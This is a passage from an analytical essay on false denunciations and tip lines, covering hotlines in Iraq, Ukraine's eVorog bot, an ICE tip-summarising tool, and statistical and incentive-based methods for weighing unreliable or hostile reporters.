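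Each additional civilian killed by the US-led coalition was followed by about 0.8 fewer useful tips the next week, and each one killed by insurgents was followed by about 0.5 more. The difference between the two reactions could be due to chance, but the direction of each stayed the same under many alternative models. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues likewise found that Afghans gave security forces more information after insurgents harmed civilians.

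Shaver and Shapiro suggest revenge as one possible reason for the extra tips. If they are right, people with a hostile motive gave the military information it found useful, much as the angry woman in Telavåg gave the Germans an accurate report.

The study's data include only tips that operators classed as valuable, based partly on what happened when troops followed them up. This was sensible because insurgents were filling the lines with junk calls, but it means the study cannot show how often people lied. If an insurgent bombing prompted ten false accusations and one good tip, only the good tip would reliably appear in the count.

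### The flooded hotline in Basra

The best evidence that a tip line can keep working despite abuse comes from *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence* (Shaver, 2016), which uses daily call records from a hotline that British forces ran in southern Iraq. From June 2006 to February 2007, about 1 percent of the calls were tips, or roughly four a day. On 10 October 2006, the line received nine tips and 2,122 false calls.

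The national line in Baghdad was also overwhelmed. According to a US military document, it received about 5,000 calls a day, and the operators could answer one in five. Three out of four calls were harassment or death threats. The operators slept on the floor under their desks because travelling home was too dangerous. They wrote about 120 reports a day with some intelligence value, and most of those got no response.

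Yet the tips that got through seem to have helped. In Basra, discoveries of roadside bombs and weapons caches rose in the two weeks after tips increased. Roadside bombings and mortar or rocket attacks fell about a week after an increase, although total attacks showed no clear change. Operators classified each call when it came in and nobody revised the labels later, so what a call led to could not affect whether it was counted as a tip.

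The statistics are less solid than the records. Shaver's full model estimates at least 84 coefficients, plus an effect for each week, from about 310 days of data, so it could easily pick up chance patterns. Griffiths reports a figure from *Small Wars, Big Data* that each additional tip in Basra in 2006 cut mortar attacks by 50 percent and roadside bombs by 15 percent. The mortar figure cannot be a stable rate, because four such tips a day would have nearly ended the mortar fire.

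Shaver also looked for signs that insurgents had planted tips to lure troops into traps or send them to the wrong place. Ambushes, assassinations and hoax bombs did not increase after the number of tips rose. Shaver found no mention of such deception in the declassified documents and only one press report of it, in which a tip led Baghdad police to a booby-trapped body.

This is reassuring only about insurgents who lied in order to kill soldiers, because they would have left traces in the attack records. A shopkeeper who wanted soldiers to search his rival's house would not have. Most of the false calls in Basra were also easy to recognise, because the callers hung up or threatened the operator rather than accusing anyone. We can infer little from the hotline's survival about how it handled a calm caller with an address and a plausible story.

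### eVorog

Ukraine tried to stop false reports before they were submitted. In March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, its Ministry of Digital Transformation launched eVorog ("e-enemy"), a Telegram chatbot for reporting Russian troops. According to LB.ua's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Telegram chatbot “eVoroh” (the enemy is here)*, users first prove their identity through Diia, the state app that holds Ukrainians' digital documents. They then choose whether they saw troops or equipment, send a photo or video, give the region and location, and describe what they saw. The ministry said that it would verify reports before passing them to the armed forces, and that the login would stop saboteurs from flooding the bot with fake images.

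Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister in charge, said the chatbot had received more than 660,000 messages over three years. That averages over 4,000 a week, but by March 2025 the bot was receiving only hundreds a week, so most reports must have come early in the war. In June 2025, Ukrinform's *Public intelligence* gave Fedorov's figure as 674,000 people rather than messages. Both could be right only if almost every user had sent just one message.

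Fedorov also said that the login makes reports high-quality and lowers the risk of Russian fakes. This is plausible, since a Russian unit would need Ukrainian identities to send fakes in bulk. But the claim comes from the minister whose department built the bot, and he did not say how many reports staff had rejected or later found to be false.

Officials have described the checks in more detail for a separate bot run by Ukraine's security service, the SSU. The head of its cyber department, Ilya Vitiuk, said the bot had received more than 100,000 reports on enemy movements. Staff clarified them through the service's own intelligence, drone operators and satellite data before sending them to artillery units. Vitiuk credited the reports with several hundred effective strikes on military convoys and the deaths of more than one Russian general. These are also official claims. A strike that followed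 a report might have happened without it, because drones and satellites were already watching the roads.

The Diia bot verifies its users' identities, while the SSU promises its users anonymity, which someone under Russian occupation has good reason to prefer. Officials can use a verified name to block or question a person who sends fakes. But the Diia check does not show that the person is telling the truth, and Daniel would pass it easily.

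Ukraine's checks work well in principle for tanks, which are large and stand in the open, so a drone can confirm a report without relying on the person who made it. The SSU also invites people to report collaborators through its bot, but satellite images cannot show whether a neighbour willingly worked for the occupiers. The SSU says these reports go straight to investigators.

### The Tehran checkpoints

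On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the American and Israeli war with Iran, Israeli drones struck checkpoints in Tehran belonging to the Basij, a paramilitary force that helps suppress protests. A senior Israeli security official told the *Wall Street Journal* that civilians had sent in tips about possible targets through Israel's Persian-language social media accounts. According to i24NEWS's *Israel is relying on information from Iranians on the ground* (2026), the official said the tips contributed to the strikes and that Israel reviews and verifies such tips before using them.

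A Reuters report by Rose (2026), *Israel targets Iranian checkpoints using tip-offs from informants, source says*, cites an anonymous source briefed on Israel's strategy. The source said that informants in Tehran had supplied the locations of three checkpoints that Israel struck over three days, but could not confirm whether these included the Basij positions that the military had announced.

There is independent evidence for the strikes. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, reported attacks on Basij checkpoints in several Tehran neighbourhoods and in the cities of Karaj and Shiraz, but did not address where the information behind the strikes came from. The claims that tips played a role and that they were verified rest on unnamed people on the Israeli side, who had reason to want Iranian security forces to feel watched by their own neighbours.

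Neither official account explains how Israel verified the information it received. Checkpoints are visible from the air, so Israel could easily have checked the location with a drone, but nobody has confirmed that it did. Neither account mentions software, so the case is not evidence for or against automated handling of tips.

### The immigration tip line

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a language model to summarise and categorise web tips since 2 May 2025, according to the official inventory of AI uses at its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS bought the system from Palantir, a data-analysis company. A month after the system went into operation, following an attack in Boulder, Colorado, DHS announced more staff and money for the tip line, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*.

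Tips can be in any language. The summary is always in English, and the model recommends a case category from a fixed list. An analyst can click a button to translate the full text of a tip that isn't in English, but the system does not require it. An analyst who skips the translation relies on the summary, including any errors in it.

The department says the tool saves analysts from sorting tips by hand and lets them reach urgent categories faster. The inventory entry gives no figure for how often the recommended category is right and does not list better detection of false tips as a benefit.

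DHS classifies the tool as "not high-impact". Under the Trump administration's rules, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). High-impact tools must meet minimum risk-management standards. The rules presume that certain law-enforcement uses are high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular use is not, as DHS did for 46 active tools. The tip tool is not among them. Its entry lists it under law enforcement, but DHS classed it as not high-impact without recording any presumption that it was high-impact.

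The classification is defensible if analysts read each tip and investigate before anyone makes an arrest, but harder to defend if the category determines which tips they ever read. The entry does not show which is the case. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, found that more than 80 percent of the risk-management fields across the whole inventory appeared to be empty.

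### Keeping up with the volume

This view depends on checking keeping pace with the number of reports. In Baghdad it did not, yet the tip line still seems to have been useful. Overloaded staff there mostly failed to answer calls or respond to reports, which wasted true tips but also meant that many false ones were never acted on. An agency that must show results might instead act on unchecked reports, and overload would then help people who make false ones.

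Software reduces only part of the work. If an agency receives 4,000 tips a day, about the FBI's usual number, and each takes ten minutes to read, the reading takes 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour shifts. Summaries that cut the reading time to two minutes per tip would reduce this to 17 shifts. But if one tip in twenty needs four hours of inquiry, such as a visit to the street or a call to the paint supplier, those 200 inquiries take another 100 shifts, and summaries don't shorten them. Anyone who claims that checks are keeping up should therefore count completed inquiries rather than tips read.

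### When ignoring a report costs more

Defenders of tip lines also have to show that ignoring true reports does more harm than acting on false ones. They can cite cases such as the 2018 high school shooting in Parkland, Florida. In January of that year, a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. The bureau later admitted that it had failed to pass the warning to its Miami office. Cruz killed seventeen people five weeks after the call.

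The trade-off can be written down. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *B* the harm that acting on a true report prevents, and *H* the harm that acting on a false one causes. Acting is worthwhile on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

If missing a true report is nine times as bad as acting on a false one, the threshold for acting is a 10 percent chance that the report is true. In the invented town where 28 percent of accusations were true, an authority that accepted this ratio would act on all fifteen accusations and harm about eleven innocent people.

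Reports are more worth having when the authority checks them, which raises *p* before anyone gets hurt, and when its first response is milder, which lowers *H*. An officer can follow up a very weak tip by walking past Marek's shop on a Tuesday night and looking at what comes out of the van, with almost no harm to Marek. The case for listening to everyone is strongest when the authority starts this way, and much weaker when it starts with a night raid or a missile strike.

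False reports also harm the authority that acts on them. At the rate Shaver and Shapiro found in Iraq, a mistaken strike that killed ten civilians would reduce the number of useful tips the following week by about eight, a third of what a typical province supplied. An army that wants good information therefore has a practical reason to check reports before it shoots, in addition to the moral reason of avoiding civilian deaths.

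But *H* is much harder to measure than *B*. A missed warning before a massacre leads to an inquiry, while a wrongful search of a paint store may leave no trace except a broken door. The Iraqi studies counted attacks, bombs and weapons caches, but not the people whom soldiers searched or detained because a caller had lied.

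## The view that algorithms can find and discount the liars

An agency can visit only a few of the places that people name, so many computer scientists look for signs of lying in the reports themselves. If hundreds of people answer overlapping questions, honest and well-informed people will tend to agree with one another. Software can use that agreement to estimate how reliable each person is and weight their reports accordingly. It can process thousands of reports in seconds without sending an officer to check them.

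Most of this research deals with medical records, paid online labelling and contradictory databases rather than denunciations. But the US Army Research Laboratory helped fund *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012).

### Counting votes and weighing them

The simplest method is majority voting. If reporters are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 percent of the time. A large crowd of people who are often wrong can therefore be accurate, provided they don't share a source or a prejudice.

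A majority vote gives an expert and a novice the same influence. A better rule multiplies each vote by a weight that depends on the reporter's accuracy, *p*:

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Someone who is right 90 percent of the time has odds of nine to one, which gives their answers a weight of 2.20, the natural logarithm of 9. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and someone who is guessing gets zero. Below 50 percent the weight is negative and the software can reverse the person's answers, so someone who is nearly always wrong is as useful as someone who is nearly always right.

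Suppose three reporters with an accuracy of 0.6 accuse a person, and one with an accuracy of 0.9 denies the accusation. The accusers' weights add up to 1.22 and the denier's weight is 2.20, so a weighted vote rejects an accusation that a majority vote would accept. If the accusation was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the chance that it is false is now about 73 percent.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that these weights produce the fewest errors, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) still uses them for two-way votes. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013), the result requires that reporters make their mistakes independently, that someone knows how accurate each of them is, and that both answers are equally likely at the start. The last condition is easy to relax. If one shop in fifty stores weapons, the accusation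 starts at a score of log(1/49), or −3.89. Independence is much harder to secure, and an agency rarely knows how accurate its reporters are.

### The Dawid–Skene method

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate observers' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. They considered patient records, in which several observers may record the same fact differently. In an invented example, five residents answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about their street, such as whether a van stopped there on a given night.

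1. Guess the truth. The software takes the majority answer to each question as correct.
2. Estimate each reporter's accuracy. Ana and Boris match the majority on nine questions out of ten, and the other three residents on six.
3. Reweight. Ana and Boris now have weights of 2.20 each, and the others 0.41 each. On the tenth question, Ana and Boris had answered no and the others yes. No now wins by 4.39 to 1.22.
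4. Repeat. With the tenth answer changed, Ana and Boris match on all ten questions and the others on only five, which reduces the others' weights to zero. No more answers change, so the software stops.

The full method replaces these firm answers with probabilities. It can also give each reporter two error rates, which helps when a reporter rarely misses an offender but often accuses innocent people.

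If the software estimates someone's accuracy as 1, it gives that person infinite weight and can never revise the estimate. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) solves this by keeping every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1. With a ceiling of 0.95, for example, nobody's weight can exceed about 2.94.

Gao and Zhou also show how much the Dawid–Skene method can improve on a majority vote. If 100 people among 10,000 always know the answer and the rest guess at random, the majority is wrong about 16 percent of the time, because the guessers' wrong votes sometimes outnumber their right ones by more than 100. The method can identify the 100 experts from their agreement across many questions, and its error rate then falls exponentially as the number of experts grows.

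Their proof requires every worker to answer every question, and the number of questions to exceed the square of the number of workers. A tip line cannot meet these conditions. The method often works with less data than the proof requires, but callers choose what to report, and many call only once. They also give only one kind of answer, since people don't call the police to report that a neighbour has no rifles.

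The method can also go wrong on a small class of questions while its overall error rate stays low. In another of Gao and Zhou's examples, half the workers are 80 percent accurate on common questions and guess on rare ones, and the other half are the reverse. The software estimates each worker's accuracy mainly from the common questions, so it gives most weight to people who are guessing on the rare ones. With 10,000 questions, of which 100 are rare, their result allows for about a dozen errors among the rare ones. The overall error rate would be about a tenth of a percent. A simple majority vote does better here because it gives equal weight to the workers who know about the rare questions.

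### Truth discovery

Truth discovery extends this procedure to sources such as websites and databases, and to questions with many possible answers. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya and one lists it as Hawaii. A majority vote picks Kenya, but truth discovery picks Hawaii because the source that lists it is more reliable on the other politicians.

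Most of these algorithms begin by trusting all sources equally, so their results can depend on whether the majority is right at the start. Li and colleagues cite one task in which 62 percent of the true answers were each found by only one or two of 18 systems. Starting from a few verified answers can help.

Some versions also check for copying. Two independent reporters who are each wrong 10 percent of the time should share about two mistakes over 200 yes-or-no questions. If they share fifteen, one is probably copying the other, or both are relying on the same rumour, and the software can reduce their combined weight. This check fails when the reporter being copied is usually right, because there are few shared mistakes to find.

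Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, tested what happens when some workers deliberately mislead the software. In one dataset, 38 workers had scored the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. Attackers making up 10 percent of the workers could shift the scores of the targeted texts by roughly ten points. They behaved like everyone else on texts where a false score would have had little effect, and the software gave them higher weights than the honest workers.

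The attackers in the strongest version of this test knew the aggregation method and every honest answer, which few informants would.

### Medians and trimmed means

Other methods limit how far any one report can move the result, without estimating who is reliable. Suppose five witnesses estimate how many armed men entered a building, and answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 50. The mean is 13.2. The median, or middle value, is 4. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest answers is 4.3. If the witness who said 5 says 50 instead, the median is still 4, but the trimmed mean rises to 19.3.

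Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that trimming can be the best possible rule. If there are *k* liars, the software drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest. The liars in their model know the truth, see everyone else's reports and work together. Trimming is the best rule when the software's penalty is proportional to the size of its error and the share of liars is small enough. The extra error the liars cause depends on their share of the reporters, *γ*, not on their number. The bound on that error grows with *γ*/(1 − 2*γ*), which is 0.125 when 10 percent of reporters are liars and 0.75 when 30 percent are.

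The table compares the methods for a large crowd in which honest reporters are right 80 percent of the time and all the liars give the same wrong answer. For the median and the trimmed mean, reporters give numbers instead, and all the liars give the same very high number.

| Method | 10 percent liars | 40 percent liars | 60 percent liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right, with 72 percent of votes | Wrong, because the truth gets 48 percent | Wrong |
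| Dawid–Skene | Right, with negative weights for the liars | Wrong, because the liars get the highest weights | Wrong |
| Median | Close to the truth | Too high, but within the range of honest estimates | Wrong |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20 percent at each end | Close to the truth | Wrong, because half the liars remain | Wrong |

The Dawid–Skene method works far better when many people guess than when a large group tells the same lie. False identities can make such a group easy to create.

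In one defence, Fang and colleagues sorted the workers who had rated an item into groups, took a weighted average within each group, and used the median of those averages. This reduced the damage, but when 30 percent of the workers were attackers, the estimates for a set of temperature forecasts were still off by nearly four degrees. A second defence did better by removing the workers whose answers changed the results most, but it required the operator to know how many attackers there were. On a tip line it could also remove the most valuable informants, since the only person to report a real crime changes the result a great deal.

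### Learning from a few trusted checks

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) covers crowds in which most people may be dishonest. An operator wants to find the best items in a large collection and asks many raters to score them. A fraction *α* of the raters are reliable, meaning that they broadly agree with the operator about which items are better and make independent errors. The rest can lie, collude and imitate the reliable ones. The software assigns items to raters at random, and the operator also scores a few randomly chosen items.

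The method looks for large groups of raters with similar preferences. Two raters seldom score the same item, so the software first fills in the missing scores, which it can do because reliable raters should rank items in roughly the same order. If at least 20 percent of raters are reliable, they form a group of at least that size, and at most five separate groups can be that large. The operator then uses its own scores to decide which group to trust.

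Without those scores, the problem can't be solved when fewer than half the raters are honest. A group of liars could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but swap the items, praising bad items as consistently as the honest raters praise good ones. No algorithm could then tell the two groups apart from their ratings alone. The operator's checks show which group is honest, but they must come after the raters have answered so that the liars can't adapt to them.

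Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 percent probability, the average quality of the selected items, on a scale from 0 to 1, will be at most *ε* below that of the best possible selection. The work for each rater and for the operator does not grow with the size of the crowd.

But the theorem is best understood as showing what is possible, because the amount of work can be enormous. If the operator wants the best tenth of the items (*β* = 0.1), 20 percent of the raters are reliable (*α* = 0.2), and *ε* is 0.1, the formula for each rater's workload, 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴), gives 12.5 million ratings, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. Steinhardt and colleagues think this part of their result could be improved. The operator would have to make several thousand checks, also before multiplying by a constant, and they show that this is close to the minimum when reliable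 raters are scarce.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) applies the idea to statistical estimates more generally. When at least half the data may be false, the software can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Someone can then identify that answer by verifying a few data points. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so if each check rules out about half the remaining candidates, three checks are enough for a list of eight. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a similar guarantee for learning simple cut-off rules from a mostly hostile crowd. The final estimate can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) looks for ways to make the candidates more accurate.

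An agency could use these ideas to estimate how common an offence is in a city, or to test a scoring model against a random sample of investigated reports. They are much less useful for judging a single report. Random assignment would mean asking strangers whether Marek stores rifles, and they would not know. His neighbours may know, but some may have quarrels with him, and asking them would spread the accusation along the street.

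The guarantee is also an average. If the software selects 1,000 reports as true and *ε* is 0.01, up to ten of them could be completely false, and all ten could be about the same person.

### Detecting liars by what they do

Fraud investigators at online companies often learn more from how accounts behave than from what they write. One sign is a burst, such as fifteen reports about a shop in an hour when it normally gets one a year. Another is a set of supposedly separate reporters who use the same device or internet address. Software can also look for groups of accounts that repeatedly act together. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao et al., 2014) described a system that compares the timing and internet addresses of users' actions. The system uncovered more than two million malicious accounts at Facebook and Instagram in a month.

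All of these signs have innocent explanations. A real shooting produces a burst of calls, and people in a shelter may share one computer. Members of a tenants' association may report the same landlord every winter because the heating fails every winter. If 1 percent of 4,000 daily tips come from coordinated campaigns, a detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 36 coordinated tips and 198 ordinary ones. Deleting everything it flagged would mostly remove tips from honest people.

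Near-identical wording used to be one of the best signs of fake submissions. Software can break each text into short runs of words and count how many two texts have in common. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. The data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million that someone had apparently assembled from a single template by swapping synonyms. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

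Language models make this kind of repetition unnecessary. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. These made up more than half of all the comments submitted, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance.

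Newer tests of whether machine-written reviews can be detected have had mixed results. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that people identified machine-written product reviews with 50.8 percent accuracy, and that language models did no better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested dedicated detection software on texts that included product and restaurant reviews. The best commercial detector made very few mistakes, while an open-source one was much less reliable. The right tool can therefore still detect machine-written text, though the results can change with a new model or a different style of writing.

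Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show which reports are false. Someone who writes poorly in the official language has a good reason to use a language model for an honest report, and Daniel can type his lie himself. Software that compares the meaning of reports instead of their wording catches rewritten copies of one story, but it can also match the reports of honest witnesses who describe the same event in different words.

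Software that tries to detect lies from a writer's style has performed poorly outside the laboratory. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, paid people to write fake hotel reviews, and their software distinguished these from real ones with about 90 percent accuracy. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried similar methods on reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious. Accuracy fell to about 68 percent but rose to around 85 percent when they added information about the reviewers' behaviour. The two Yelp figures measure how often the software agreed with Yelp's filter, which also makes mistakes.

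The paid writers had mostly made up their hotel stays, but Daniel has seen the van and the back room, so he needs to invent only the rifles.

### The reliable reporter who lies once

Suppose Daniel has sent the police fifty earlier tips, and 49 were right. His weight is log 49, or about 3.9, and ten reporters with an accuracy of 0.6 would be needed to outvote him. But nobody else has reported anything about Marek's back room, so Daniel's vote is the only one.

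The Dawid–Skene method would make this slightly worse. Its initial estimate for Marek's shop would be Daniel's answer, so it would count the lie as another correct report and raise his weight to 3.91. If the police instead searched the shop and recorded the tip as false, he would have 49 correct reports out of 51 and a weight of 3.2, still enough to outvote seven of those other reporters combined.

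The error comes from what Li and colleagues call the source consistency assumption, that a source is equally likely to be right about everything. Daniel would have accused Marek with or without the rifles, which an algorithm cannot learn from fifty tips about shoplifters. The ratio between the two chances is therefore 1, and the correct weight for this report is log 1, or zero.

Most of the methods above do not help when a false report is the only report. The median of one report is that report, and trimming needs other reports to compare it with. Behavioural detection has no suspicious pattern to flag when one man writes in his own words on his own phone.

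Limiting the weights helps a little. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a rule that weights reporters with short track records by *p* − ½. It would give Daniel 0.48 and the less accurate reporters 0.1 each, so outvoting him would take five of them instead of ten. But those five would still have to come forward, and the same limit would reduce the influence of an honest expert who is the only person to notice something.

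Keeping a separate track record for each subject, which Li and colleagues also describe, would help more in this case. Daniel has a good record on shoplifting and none on weapons, so the weight given to his reports about weapons could start at zero. A false report from an informant with a good record on weapons would still get through. Narrower categories also leave fewer cases to learn from. Someone who has been right three times out of three could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 30 to 100 percent. The relevant category here is Daniel's reports about his competitors, and Marek may be the only competitor he has ever reported.

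Starting from a realistic base rate protects Marek even if nobody detects the lie. If one shop in a thousand stores weapons, the log-odds that the accusation is true start at −6.9, and adding 3.9 for Daniel's report raises the probability to only about 5 percent. The same base rate lowers the probability assigned to true accusations of rare crimes just as much, so an agency that fears missing an attack may be reluctant to use it.

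*To Save Mobile Crowdsourcing from Cheap-talk* (Hao and Duan, 2023) comes closest to modelling Daniel's motive. It cites residents who sent false crash reports to the navigation app Waze to keep traffic away from their streets. In its model, reporters know the truth but have a hidden interest in a high or low rating. Taking a majority vote then does worse than ignoring the reports, because the vote mostly reflects how many reporters have each interest. A platform that anticipates these interests can do better, since even a biased reporter may sometimes tell the truth to be believed. The gains grow when several reporters have opposing interests or one reporter reports over many rounds, but Marek's case has only one reporter and one round.

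Trusted checks catch a false report only if investigators check that report. If they verify a random one in a hundred, they have a 99 percent chance of missing it. They could instead verify every report that might lead to a raid, however reliable the reporter, and use the reporters' reliability weights only to decide which to verify first.

Software could also search for connections between the accuser and the accused, and would quickly find two hardware shops on the same street. As the Norwegian case showed, a hostile reporter can be right, so if the software finds a connection, the police should set aside Daniel's track record and look for other evidence. An anonymous tip line cannot run this search, because nobody there knows who sent the report.

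## The view that rewards and penalties can make honesty pay

Algorithms that weigh reporters' answers deal with lies after people have told them. Mechanism design, an approach from economics, aims to remove the incentive to lie by writing rules under which self-interested people do what the rule-maker wants. If an authority can change what people gain from a true report, a false report or silence, it may not need to work out who is honest.

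### Paying reporters by one another's answers

The simplest way to reward honesty is to check an answer and pay for accuracy. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant for questions whose answers nobody will check. The operator pays each reporter according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. As *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains, this relies on one person's observations carrying information about another's.

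In an invented example, the police ask Ana and Boris, who live opposite Marek's shop, whether a van stopped there last night. Each of them sees a van on 20 percent of nights. When Ana sees one, there is an 80 percent chance that Boris sees it too, and when she doesn't, the chance is 5 percent. The software turns a "yes" from Ana into a forecast, *f*, of 80 percent that Boris will also say yes, and a "no" into a forecast of 5 percent. It then pays her, in dollars,

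10 × (1 − (*b* − *f*)²)

where *b* is 1 if Boris says yes and 0 if he says no. If Boris tells the truth, Ana can expect these payments:

| What Ana saw | If she says yes | If she says no |
|---|---|---|
| A van | $8.40 | $2.78 |
| No van | $3.90 | $9.53 |

Telling the truth has the higher payoff in both rows, and the same is true for Boris. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

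Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. Two honest reporters average $9.30 each a night, but each would earn $9.98 if both always said no without looking out of the window, and $9.60 if both always said yes. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives this as one of two main reasons why few organisations use peer prediction, the other being that the operator must know the probabilities in advance. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* shows how to choose a payment formula under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium, which helps with the first problem.

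People can find the dishonest equilibria in practice. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers repeatedly played a very simple peer-prediction game, and the researchers showed them what they could earn. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that these workers told the truth less often than workers whose pay gave them no reason to be honest. Many people are truthful by default, but the workers in the game had learned from the payments to coordinate instead.

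Occasional checks may work better than peer prediction alone. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analysed a scheme that sometimes pays people for agreeing with a verified answer and otherwise pays them a flat fee. They proved that it gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction schemes while needing fewer verified answers. An agency that can afford a few investigations would probably do better to spend its money on them than on peer prediction.

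### When the reporter wants the outcome

All of this assumes that Ana cares only about the payment. Suppose she saw no van but wants the police to close Marek's shop. Saying yes lowers her expected payment by $5.63. If the lie is worth $500 to her, the police would have to multiply every payment by about 89 to make honesty the better choice, and they would then pay more than $800 on average for an honest answer.

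*Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (2020) derives conditions under which payments can still work when people's reason to lie depends on a statistic computed from everyone's data. That setting is more promising than Daniel's, because one resident among thousands can barely move a citywide average and so gains little by lying, whereas Daniel's report is the only one about Marek's back room.

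An authority that cannot outbid a liar's gain can threaten a penalty instead. Let *B* be what the reporter gains if the authority removes the rival, *q* the chance that the report leads to action, *c* the chance that someone exposes the lie, and *F* the penalty. Lying pays when

*qB* > *cF*

If removing Marek is worth $1,000 to Daniel and the police act on half of such reports, he can expect to gain $500 from a false report. A $2,000 penalty will deter him only if the chance of exposure is at least 25 percent.

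That is hard to achieve because the police must investigate, establish that the report was false, trace it to Daniel, and prove that he lied rather than made a mistake. If the chances of success at these steps are 50, 80, 60 and 30 percent, the chance of completing all four is about 7 percent, and the penalty would have to be about $6,900. In Marek's case, the police could not establish that the report was false, because a note in the file suggested that someone might have moved the weapons.

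Acting on fewer reports may not help either. If only a police search can expose a lie, then *c* equals *q* times *r*, where *r* is the chance that a search exposes the liar. The *q* on each side cancels, and lying is worthwhile whenever *B* > *rF*. With the same figures, half of all searches based on lies would have to end in a penalty to deter lying, however rarely the police searched. A check before the search is much more useful, because it both lowers *q* and raises *c*.

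Rewards increase the expected gain from lying. If the authority pays *R* for every report that leads to action, lying is worthwhile when *q*(*B* + *R*) > *cF*, so even someone with no grudge may have a reason to lie, as the bounties in Afghanistan showed. An authority can avoid most of this problem by paying only after it has independently confirmed the report.

The formula describes someone who calculates. Deterrence depends on how likely Daniel thinks he is to be exposed, which may be far from the real chance, and a person who denounces a neighbour in a rage may not think about exposure at all.

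### Learning from people with a stake in the result

People who supply training data may also care about the model's output. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, give the example of Zara, a clothing company whose demand forecasts used store managers' shipment requests. Managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce.

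Averaging people's reports gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three shopkeepers tell the police how many patrols a week their street needs, and they sincerely want 2, 4 and 9. If the police use the mean, honest answers lead to 5 patrols, but the third shopkeeper can get the 9 he wants by asking for 21. If the police use the median, they send 4 patrols, and he cannot raise that number by exaggerating.

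*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) studies the same problem for models that predict a different number for each case. If each person cares about the prediction for only one case, a model that minimises the sum of absolute errors gives nobody a reason to lie. Minimising absolute errors corresponds to taking a median, whereas ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which corresponds to taking a mean.

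Making a rule truthful reduces its accuracy. For a linear model with *d* adjustable coefficients, Huang and colleagues designed a truthful rule whose squared error is at most *d* + 1 times the smallest possible, and proved that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a lower multiple. The multiple is 2 for a single median and 11 for a model with ten coefficients. Randomised rules can reduce the multiple of 11 to about 1.83 if people's dislike of an error is proportional to its size, but not if it is proportional to the square of its size. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Huang and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which ordinary regression led to more misreporting than a truthful rule.

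*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) considers several people who give yes-or-no labels to the same cases. Each wants the finished classifier to agree with their own labels as often as possible. One method picks a person at random and uses the classifier that best fits that person's labels. The person picked gets the classifier they like best by being honest, and nobody else's labels affect the result, so no one gains by lying. On average, the method contradicts at most three times as many labels as the best classifier would.

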